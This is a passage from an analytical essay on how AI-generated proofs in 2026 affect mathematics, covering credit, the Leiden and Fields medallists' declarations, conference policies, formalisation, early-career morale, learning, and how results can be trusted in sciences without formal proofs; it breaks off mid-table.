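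Torres sees signs of a pattern, because Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, mathematicians in Dresden, suspect that OpenAI's models learned from their private ChatGPT conversations about another problem. Neither suspicion has been proved, so together they are weak evidence of a pattern. But they do show how little outsiders can check when a company owns both the model and the tools its rivals use for research.

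Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone and joined in "admiration and celebration". The society stressed that the solution followed a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. It made no accusation about Codex. Its main worry was that OpenAI had used an internal model unavailable to other mathematicians, which it called "a major problem" for open science.

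### Two declarations

Mathematicians had begun preparing for such conflicts a year earlier. In September 2025, 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics, and 16 of them started drafting a statement of principles. They released the Leiden Declaration on 2 June 2026. One of the drafters, Michael Harris of Columbia University, describes its purpose in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). He says the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, whereas AI companies value mathematics as a step towards machines with general intelligence. He wants mathematicians to keep control of their subject.

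The Leiden declaration lists values to preserve, two of which bear directly on the September dispute. Results should have specific authors who take both credit and responsibility, and nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. The drafters also warn against announcing results through press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them. By late July more than 3,000 people had signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

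The Fields medallists' declaration is shorter and angrier. Tao (2026) published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, and that it could help people understand mathematics. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

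### The proxy argument

A proxy is something we measure because we can't easily measure what we care about. A school might use exam results as a proxy for how much its pupils have learned, for example. This works until teachers start drilling pupils in past papers, which can raise the results without the pupils learning much more. The medallists' argument about famous problems has the same form:

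1. The goal of mathematics is for people to understand it better.
2. A famous problem is one that experts have failed to solve with the methods they know. When people were the only ones solving such problems, a solution almost always contained a new idea.
3. Other mathematicians then studied the idea, simplified it and eventually taught it to students. So solved problems were a good sign of growing understanding.
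4. An AI system can solve a problem by trying far more combinations of known methods than people can, or with a proof that nobody reads. Companies also have reasons to choose problems for their fame and to move on quickly.
5. A solution is therefore weaker evidence of new understanding than it used to be, and the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of progress.

The medallists go further and say that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground". This doesn't follow from the five steps. Suppose people used to solve ten famous problems a decade, nine of them with a new method, and AI systems now solve a hundred, twenty of them with a new method. Someone who counts solutions will think progress is ten times as fast. That is misleading, because the number of new methods has only slightly more than doubled, but mathematics still has more new methods than before.

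The medallists' argument that the race does harm also depends on the claim that it stops people from learning things they would otherwise have learned. They expect this because students develop their skills by working on problems, and because ideas survive only if people are willing to take them up. William Thurston's experience with foliations supports the second reason, since students left that field when they heard that he was solving everything in it.

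Gowers, who didn't sign, has a story from childhood that supports the first. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the cubes, the differences between them, and then the differences between those:

$$\begin{aligned}
&1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125\\
&7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61\\
&12,\ 18,\ 24\\
&6,\ 6
\end{aligned}$$

He noticed that repeated differences of consecutive $n$th powers eventually equal the constant $n!$ (for cubes, $3\times2\times1=6$). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but discovering it himself later helped him understand polynomials much better.

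The story also suggests a reply to the medallists, which is that people can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that, so he learned just as much. People may still lose the motivation to spend years on a solved problem, which is probably a greater danger for professional research than for a curious child.

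### Do the cases fit?

Navier–Stokes is the strongest example for the proxy argument. Experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself, and the Clay problem was meant to capture this question. OpenAI's model solved the problem as written by using the option that allows an external force, which most experts found much less interesting. But people had left that option in the rules, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had chosen to pursue it before any AI did. People also learned from the result, because they went on to prove exactly why the method needs a force.

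The two Erdős problems fit the argument badly because both AI proofs contained a new idea, which experts soon named and used elsewhere. Anthropic announced a result about the zeta function in August, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it also seems to contain a new idea. James Maynard, who later signed the medallists' declaration, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

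Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, finds "some tremendous ideas" in the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October (*Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, 2026). But he calls the manuscripts atrociously written and says they violate mathematicians' standards for crediting earlier work. If he is right, the solutions do contain ideas, but other people will find them harder to understand.

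So the evidence supports a modest version of the fifth step. A solved problem no longer guarantees that anybody has understood something new, and people have to look at each solution to find out. The evidence doesn't show that AI solutions usually lack ideas, and the medallists never claim they do. It is too early to test the claim about fertile ground, since the effects on students and neglected fields would take years to appear.

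### Is understanding the goal?

Some mathematicians reject the first step of the argument. Perhaps the main reason Gowers gives for not signing is that mathematicians differ in what they want. Some mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others do the reverse. Most are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks this variety has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their attitude was wrong. Thomas Hales has a different main priority, the reliability of mathematics.

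On the other side, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who signed both declarations, says in a statement published by the University of Edinburgh that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics". Collas (2026) calls understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. Klainerman makes the case with an example from algebra. One formula solves any quadratic equation, and more complicated formulas solve equations of degree three and four. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists for degree five. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved with such a formula. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but they use Galois's theory everywhere.

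The example shows why a theory can be worth more than the answer to one question. But Abel's answer was also useful, because people could stop looking for a formula and try to explain why there wasn't one. Gowers could fairly say that mathematics needed both men.

This disagreement is partly about values, so no AI proof will end it. It matters less in practice than it may seem, because someone who mainly wants to solve problems still needs to understand the methods. The two sides differ most over a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis from which nobody has yet extracted an idea. A problem-solver would already consider it a triumph, even if somebody else had found it, but De Toffoli and Duede, who want proofs to be intelligible, called such a triumph empty.

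### Have standards always changed?

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expects their objections to seem less convincing over time. He argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed many times. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, then learned to trust symbolic calculation, and later accepted proofs by computer and proofs too long for any one person to take in. They already use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood. In his view, building on a machine's formally checked proof only adds to the tools they have.

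He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Satellites now do it for everyone, and nobody regrets that. He thinks that if machines can easily solve the most famous problems, we will have learned that those problems weren't as hard as we believed.

Nguyen is right that standards have changed, and that is a good reason not to treat today's as permanent. But it doesn't show that every change is an improvement. Mathematicians accepted the computer proof of the four-colour theorem and still kept looking for a better one. The comparison with longitude also leaves out the medallists' wish to understand why a theorem is true. Sailors can get the position they wanted from a satellite, but nobody would learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true from a kernel's check of its proof.

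Nguyen replies that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", since the world is full of useful things that we don't understand. This is a good defence of using AI theorems in engineering or as steps in other proofs, but a weaker answer to people who study mathematics to understand it. Years before these results, Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, raised the underlying issue in an essay on how machines that reason would change what mathematicians value.

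### What will AI do next?

Mathematicians who agree about what AI can do now can still disagree because they expect different things from it in the future. In July Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted in a lecture that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and good definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible, arguing that the results so far don't justify it and that it demoralises young mathematicians.

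The demoralising effect of the forecast is a reason to be careful about how one makes it, but doesn't affect whether it is true. Recent experience favours people who expect fast progress. 闻乐 reports that Lijie Chen joined OpenAI at the start of 2026 expecting AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2028. AI solved one in September 2026. The month before, OpenAI had announced a result on a problem about multicolour Ramsey numbers that Gowers hadn't necessarily expected anyone to solve in his lifetime. These surprises were all about proving theorems, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI can invent concepts, which Klainerman doubts.

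Calegari thinks a good forecast about theorems still wouldn't mean the end of mathematics. The October manuscripts hardly addressed the central problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. He argues that even a machine that solved them all would not have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) is optimistic for another reason. He thinks the attention to theorem proving has hidden many other ways AI could help mathematicians.

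Gowers takes the possibility of superhuman AI more seriously than either of them. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines that machines solve most problems, check the proofs formally and explain them in as much detail as anyone likes, and he asks whether we should resist such a future. It would take much of the fun out of research, but he finds it hard to argue that everyone should wait longer for answers because a few people enjoy looking for them.

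Gowers's greater fear is that mathematical culture could disappear. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the libraries would be intact, but it would take decades for anyone to learn to use them again. Gowers thinks AI could cause something similar more slowly, if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. He wants mathematicians to try very hard to prevent this. He mostly agrees with the medallists here, and they differ mainly about what to give up to prevent it.

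### Who gets the credit?

The Leiden drafters ask mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship", meaning that credit and responsibility should always belong to people. Companies have handled authorship differently. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the Navier–Stokes paper, while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. For the August result on the zeta function, Anthropic says that Claude offered to write the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then examined the work.

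Gowers doubts that the Leiden rule can cover every case. People explained the unit distance proof very well, and the model built on earlier human mathematics, but nobody has credited the solution to a person, and he thinks nobody should. He seems right about credit. But a person still has to take responsibility for the paper, whether or not they had the idea, because a model can't answer a referee's complaint next year or lose its reputation over a mistake. A rule that names a responsible person for every paper would be easier to defend than one that gives people all the credit.

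The usual way of giving credit in mathematics caused problems long before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but others had little to gain because he had already claimed the result. An AI company that announces hundreds of theorems can create the same problem on a larger scale.

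Gowers suggests changing what mathematicians reward. If one person gets a model to solve a problem with a single prompt and another works out how to explain the solution, he would give most of the credit to the second. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes something similar in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants a new and compelling "motivated explanation" to earn the kind of academic credit traditionally given for proving an open problem.

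M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appeared with Nguyen's, complains that the medallists missed an opportunity to call for such changes. Universities have judged people by their lists of papers for decades, so he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing papers. His criticism of the institutions is fair, but it doesn't excuse a company that fails to cite the people whose work it used.

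### Who controls the work?

Several proposals would make disputes about credit easier to settle. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao helped to write, recommends recording the models and tools behind a result and every point where a person intervened. Such a record would have answered some of the questions about the Navier–Stokes proof, if OpenAI had let outsiders see it. The survey also recommends that reviewers judge originality separately from correctness.

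Klainerman proposes that universities form a consortium to run powerful AI tools themselves, with enforceable guarantees that nobody will exploit unpublished ideas. This responds directly to the worry about Codex. It would also help with the European Mathematical Society's complaint about closed models, although the consortium might struggle to get models as good as those companies keep for their own use.

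Gowers is less concerned about training on published work. Mathematicians are delighted when students learn from their papers, so he asks why they should object when a machine does. That is a reasonable question about published papers, but it doesn't apply to drafts in a private session, which their authors have not yet decided to share.

He also thinks that mathematicians have more power over companies than the Leiden drafters fear. A company can't make people find its theorems interesting, and when experts point out what a result doesn't do, the company tends to take that as its next challenge. Harris would probably answer that companies still decide which challenges to take up and when. Both can be right, because mathematicians can influence companies' goals without having any say over how companies pursue them.

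### Changing views and company ties

Some of the best-known participants changed their positions during the year. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years, and he appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that by September Tao had mixed feelings about the video. He thought the situation had become much worse, with companies racing to build autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

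Gowers mostly changed his mind about what the models could do. In May he wrote on *Gowers's Weblog* that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had considerably raised his estimate of their ability. By late July he had twice seen a newer model solve, from a single prompt, a problem he had worked on. He was pleased to have the answers but found the experience unpleasant. He had also lost one of his main reasons for researching automated theorem proving.

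Many of the participants have ties to the companies. Alpöge, Bubeck and Nguyen are employees. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI, which gives him early access to some models and free use of others, but he says it has never paid him. Tao has collaborated with the AI industry, so he could not sign a letter about the dangers of AI from 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, but he supported it and published it on his blog (Green 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*).

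These ties are a good reason to be cautious when someone describes events inside a company, as Bubeck did and as Alpöge might. They are less useful for predicting opinions. Tao became more critical of the companies despite having worked with them, and Gowers declined to sign against them even though their models had overtaken his own project. Academics without company ties have interests too, since AI threatens a system of prizes and jobs in which they have done well. Gowers says this system has rewarded him hugely. Silicon Reckoner's *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics* quotes a question about the Leiden Declaration that Rodrigo Ochigame answered. He rejected the suggestion that the declaration's supporters were defending an outdated profession, and said he wasn't worried that any technology would make mathematics obsolete.

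## Can human understanding keep pace with AI proofs?

Most people in these disputes want somebody to explain the new proofs, but there may not be enough mathematicians to do it. Terence Tao took up this problem in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon be good at research, and to think about what they would then want from mathematics. In an essay version of the lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that proofs used to be scarce and are becoming plentiful. He expects journals, prizes and hiring rules to work badly from now on, because they mostly date from when proofs were scarce.

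### The first proof and the right proof

Tao starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and then adds requirements to it. Counting solutions would reward false ones, and mathematicians were receiving false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a correct one, so somebody has to check each proof. Even a correct proof may be one that nobody understands, so it also has to be written up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it, and eventually it has to reach the textbooks. Tao calls everything after the checking "proof digestion."

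| Stage | What it should produce | How far AI can speed it up, according to Tao |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | A solution | Considerably |
| Checking it | Confidence that the solution is correct | Considerably, partly by writing formal proofs |
| Exposition | A text that other mathematicians can follow | Partly, with improvement likely |
| Acceptance | Approval by referees, and use in other people's work | A little, by filtering out poor submissions |
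| Canonicalisation | A place in the textbooks | Least of all |

In the last stage, mathematicians state the result in its natural generality, connect it with related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, in 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss found the first complete proof of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers. His proof was an induction with eight cases. He later found several other proofs, and textbooks usually teach proofs derived from those.

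Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. AI can perhaps help with it more than he suggests, because it can produce several proofs of a theorem for people to compare, as it did for Euclid's propositions. But people usually learn which proof is best by using the theorem for years.

If AI speeds up only the first two stages, proofs will pile up at the third. Suppose people in some field find 100 proofs a year and digest 90, so the backlog grows by 10. If AI raises the number of new proofs to 1,000 and helps people digest 180, the backlog grows by 820 a year, even though people understand twice as many new proofs as before.

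Keeping pace mainly means digesting the proofs that contain ideas. It can't mean understanding every proof, since most papers had few readers even before AI. But somebody has to look at a proof to find out whether it contains ideas. Tao reports that the Erdős Problems website had dozens of AI-written proofs by the summer. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to check them, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to do so.

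A poorly understood proof can also hold up other people's work. In a survey in the autumn, one graduate student or postdoc described a fully AI-generated paper that was highly relevant to their project. They couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly. Their project had been stuck for several weeks.

### Asking authors to explain

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. He also proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

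The rule would give authors a good reason to understand their own papers, but applying it to announcements could slow understanding down. Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample without an explanation, and other people found one within days because they could see the formula. So the rule makes more sense for journals, which give authors credit, than for first announcements.

Such a rule wasn't necessary when a paper was itself evidence that its author understood the subject. Hadari and Koberda describe how AI has weakened that evidence. In late September, one of them was reading a paper for a journal and began to suspect that AI had written it all. The author had disclosed some help from AI, but too vaguely to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The paper didn't show whether its author had studied every line.

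The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for separate evidence that they understand their work. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, nobody may author more than five submissions. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every author must be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

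Authors also have to send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require an author to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The organisers call these rules experiments. Despite the limit of five papers per person, the public list of STOC submissions showed 1,665 papers in early November, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess. The final number may be lower, because papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn. The limit prevents one person from submitting dozens of papers, but the total can still rise if many people each submit one more than last year.

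The programme committee has 99 members. If every paper gets three reviews, each member has to provide or arrange an average of about 24 reviews for 800 papers, or about 50 for 1,665.

The video is probably a fair test of whether an author can state the key idea of a proof, but a weaker test of deeper understanding, because a speaker can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos helped. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, is asking participants in another leading theory conference what that conference should change.

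Other projects try to reward explanation directly. Tao lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a journal that publishes peer-reviewed videos of research talks, so a good talk can count as a publication. He also lists Palomar, a registry of formalised proofs, which can help people find out what somebody has already checked, though they will still need someone to explain it.

### Formalising mathematics so that people can use it

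In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) calls for a formal library of all known mathematics. He has wanted a single searchable and checked record of the subject since 2024, and he argues that AI systems can now formalise proofs on a large scale. Avigad and colleagues share the goal but worry about the rush. The seven include Kevin Buzzard and several other leading developers of Mathlib.

Their main condition is that people must be able to use the result. In February, Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which a team of people was already formalising. The team tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional case, but found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof that people couldn't build on was worth very little.

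Avigad and colleagues say that a lousy formalisation is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from doing good work. This seems plausible, since a university or funding agency may not want to pay for a second formal proof of a theorem that already has one, even if the first is useless.

Mathlib is the best example of what they mean by doing it well. *Mathlib's values*, by the Lean Community, explains that experts in both the mathematics and Lean review new code, and that the maintainers promise to keep it working indefinitely. They also want theorems to be general, with as few assumptions as possible. For example, the formula for $1+2+\dots+n$ is more useful when stated for any list of equally spaced numbers, because it then also covers $3+7+11+\dots$. To generalize it, somebody has to understand the pairing proof well enough to notice that it needs only equal steps.

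AI companies are also trying to make their libraries more useful. On 4 November Axiom Math released a formal version of the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. The company's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* says every Lean statement links to its source passage, so readers can move between the code and the prose. The library has 16 million lines, about eight times as many as Mathlib. Whether it meets the group's condition depends on how many people and AI systems build on it.

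*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes a more modest project, the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them. This is a sensible use of experts' time, because Lean's kernel can check a proof but not whether the formal statement means what people intended.

Formalisation can also teach the person who does it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues that people who formalise mathematics understand it better and leave a record of that understanding. Taylor agrees that work to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because you have to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

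When AI does all the work, nobody gets this benefit. Taylor therefore guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore how a proof or a whole research area fits together. When he only needs to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets AI write the Lean code with little guidance.

### The supply of mathematicians

All this depends on people who have spent years learning the subject. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting them. They received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and about 85% were graduate students. Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.

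That is about 186 people. The survey was an online form that spread through colleagues, email lists and word of mouth. Nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't answer, and those who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. The percentage also doesn't measure how far the probabilities fell. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%.

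The survey opened on 17 September, nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, and closed on 8 October. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, and all came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check". The answers are good evidence that many young mathematicians felt discouraged that month, but they don't reliably show how many will leave.

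The written comments point to a difficulty with Tao's plan. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone paying for proof digestion on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mostly from people who already had permanent jobs. Another, who associated the word "digestion" with AI companies, asked the researchers not to use it. Others were more hopeful and expected good teaching and exposition to count for more in future.

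In another comment, a respondent explains how AI could unintentionally reduce the supply of experts. The respondent's first paper began when an older graduate student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do them today, but the respondent learned a lot from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of their PhD. They suggest that mathematicians keep giving such projects to students.

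### Learning by struggling

In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Pavel Etingof (2026) encourages readers to use AI but warns them not to let it do their exercises. He compares letting AI do them to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. He thinks people can develop the understanding they need for research only by struggling with problems, and that this matters most for those with the least experience.

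In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) explains that students learn to keep track of assumptions and to tell what matters from what doesn't by trying an idea, getting stuck and trying again. For instance, a student who tries to add up the squares by pairing them will fail, but will discover that the method needs equal steps between the numbers and why, which a chatbot's correct formula wouldn't teach them.

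People also learn a great deal by reading, and they learn nothing from being stuck for a month on a misprint, so not all difficulty is good. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what students should attempt before they see the answer. Moradifam makes a similar point about calculators, which do no harm to students who already understand arithmetic but can harm those who use them before they understand it.

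Some of the evidence for skill loss is self-reported. One respondent to the survey sometimes lets AI explain an argument step by step to avoid working it out, and feels this is "making me stupider", because each time it gets harder to go back. Another gets stuck less often but has missed obvious observations that weren't among the AI's suggestions. When it offers five ideas, they find it hard to look for a sixth. These reports are believable, but people are poor judges of their own abilities, and other respondents said AI had helped them learn.

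Better evidence comes from schools. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints designed with teachers, which avoided most of the harm.

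That experiment fits Etingof's advice that beginners should try a problem first and then ask for hints. It doesn't show what happens to a doctoral student over five years, or to a professor who already has the skills. School exercises are also much easier than research, where people may still struggle a lot even with AI.

### Explanations on demand

AI may also help people learn faster. Moradifam describes it as an unusually patient tutor. A student can ask for another example or a simpler starting point, and can ask basic questions without embarrassment. The benefit may be greatest for people outside strong departments, who often have nobody nearby to ask about advanced mathematics. One survey respondent said they now understand papers much faster because they no longer have to wait to meet with their adviser.

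Experienced mathematicians benefit too. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage in his career and uses it for many things, including summarising recent developments. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, imagine that readers could ask a model for a proof that a paper leaves to them, both in ordinary prose and in a form that a computer can check.

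These uses address the backlog. If each reader can get a missing step explained in a minute, authors have less to write and experts have fewer questions to answer. But a beginner may not notice when an explanation is wrong. Baker and Tao are well placed to notice because they learned mathematics before they had such help.

The First Proof project has measured how well AI writes mathematics, using research problems whose solutions their contributors know but have never posted online. In its second round, which Tao describes, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. On seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

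This is an impressive result for models that were public in May 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But a problem counted as a success if at least one system solved it, so if each system gave one solution per problem, seven successes could mean anything from 7 to 28 good solutions out of 40. The expert referees judged whether a solution was acceptable, but didn't test whether anyone who read it could then do something new.

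Tao found the grammar and formatting of AI writing in the summer nearly perfect, but he thought the text often dwelt on trivial points and hurried past the new idea, or even obscured it. He also found that it often failed to relate the result to earlier work.

### Mistaking fluent text for understanding

Better writing might not solve the problem, because Tao thinks a proof can be too smooth. People usually leave signs of difficulty in the hard parts of a proof, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. Readers use these signs to see where to slow down. If AI polishes every step equally, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers.

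A few difficult papers by a great mathematician are weak evidence that difficulty is good for readers, since many other readers probably gave up. Readers should also be able to ask an AI system to mark the hard steps. Tao's point is more worrying for readers who don't know that anything is missing.

Klowden and Tao describe a related problem for experts. Before checking a proof line by line, experienced mathematicians get a first impression of its quality, which Klowden and Tao compare to a smell. A proof smells right if it makes sense as a story and explains clearly where the difficulty lies. AI can write "odorless" proofs, which look like good human ones and may even pass a formal check but give surprisingly little insight. Good presentation is no longer evidence that the author thought carefully.

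Students may also overestimate their own understanding. Moradifam connects this with what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A chatbot's fluent explanation can give students the same impression, because each sentence makes sense as they read it.

Readers can test whether they understood an explanation by putting it away and trying a new question. Suppose an AI system has used complex numbers and their norms to explain why the product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares. Does the same hold for sums of three squares? A reader who remembers only that the explanation was clear might say yes. But $3=1+1+1$ and $5=4+1+0$ are both sums of three squares, and their product, $15$, is not. Someone who had followed the argument would at least hesitate, because extending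 it would require a number system whose norm is a sum of three squares, and the complex numbers don't provide one.

AI could ask such questions as well as answer them. Moradifam suggests that it might one day examine students orally, with follow-up questions that depend on their answers. Few universities have enough staff to do this for every student. He leaves open whether an AI examiner would be reliable enough for important exams.

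## When can an AI result be trusted in a science without proofs?

Mathematicians who can't follow an AI proof can still find out whether it is correct. Researchers in other sciences often can't check AI results so easily. Suppose an AI system reports that a new material would let a battery store twice as much energy. Someone has to make the material and measure it to check this, because reading the report isn't enough.

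Anyone who downloads a formal proof has all the evidence its author had, and so doesn't need to trust the author. A scientific paper mostly describes evidence that exists somewhere else, so readers have to believe the description or repeat the work.

### What takes the place of a proof check

The most direct substitute for a proof is an experiment. Chemists can test the battery claim by building the battery, but a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument can mislead them. Other groups therefore replicate important results by repeating the work with their own samples and equipment. Many results fail to replicate. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated psychology studies and got a statistically significant result for only 36% of them.

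A quicker test is to train a model on part of the data and try it on the rest, known as held-out data. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a misleading pattern running through the whole collection. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Such a classifier can do well on held-out photos from the same collection and still fail on a photo of a wolf without snow.

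A track record can justify trust in a new result without a new test. If a weather model has made good forecasts every day for ten years, people can reasonably rely on tomorrow's forecast, provided tomorrow's weather resembles the weather on record. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that even an AI system more accurate than people may not stay accurate in new areas. To find out whether it does, people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system.

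Knowing the mechanism behind a result helps people predict where it will stop holding. If chemists know that a material stores energy because ions fit between its layers, they can expect trouble with larger ions. But people can sometimes trust a result without knowing its mechanism. Doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without a full explanation of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would call such treatments "verified" but not yet "understood", and they want papers on AI-found results to state whether anyone can explain those results. A convincing mechanism isn't enough to establish a result either, since many drugs that should work in theory fail in trials.

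### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The table orders kinds of claim roughly by how cheaply and conclusively people can test them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit answer | The Jacobian counterexample | Put the numbers into the formula | Almost nothing |
| A theorem with a formal proof | The Riemann hypothesis | Run several kernels | The formal statement, or every kernel at once |
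| The performance of a program | A new method sorts lists faster | Time it on many lists | It may be slow on lists nobody tried |
| A short-range forecast | The temperature in two weeks | Wait, and compare many forecasts with the weather | Conditions may change |
| A laboratory prediction | A molecule binds to a certain protein | Do the experiment, in days or months | Measurement errors, or different behaviour in the body |
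| An effect on patients | A drug lowers blood pressure | Run a randomised trial, often for years | Chance, rare side effects, or patients unlike those in the trial |
| The effect of a past event | A school reform raised wages 20 years later | Compare regions with and without the reform | The regions may differ in other ways |
| A unique event long ago | How life on Earth began | Look for indirect evidence | Several accounts may fit it |

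A single paper can contain claims that need different kinds of checking. In a paper about a drug, Lean could check a derivation and a statistician could rerun the analysis in an afternoon, but neither check would show that the drug works.

AI makes all these kinds of claim easier to produce, but it speeds up some tests more than others. A computer can check thousands of short proofs in an hour, while a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. So the backlog of untested claims is likely to grow fastest where tests are slow.

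### How many positive results are true?

Tests in most sciences sometimes give the wrong answer, so we need to know how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. The test detects 80% of the true ones (its power) and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones (its false-positive rate).

Of the 50 true hypotheses, the test detects 40. Of the 950 false ones, it accepts 47.5 on average. The share of positive results that are true is therefore

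$$\frac{40}{40+47.5}\approx 46\%.$$

Now suppose an AI system generates 10,000 hypotheses, of which only 1% are true, and the researchers use the same test.

| | 1,000 hypotheses, 5% true | 10,000 AI hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
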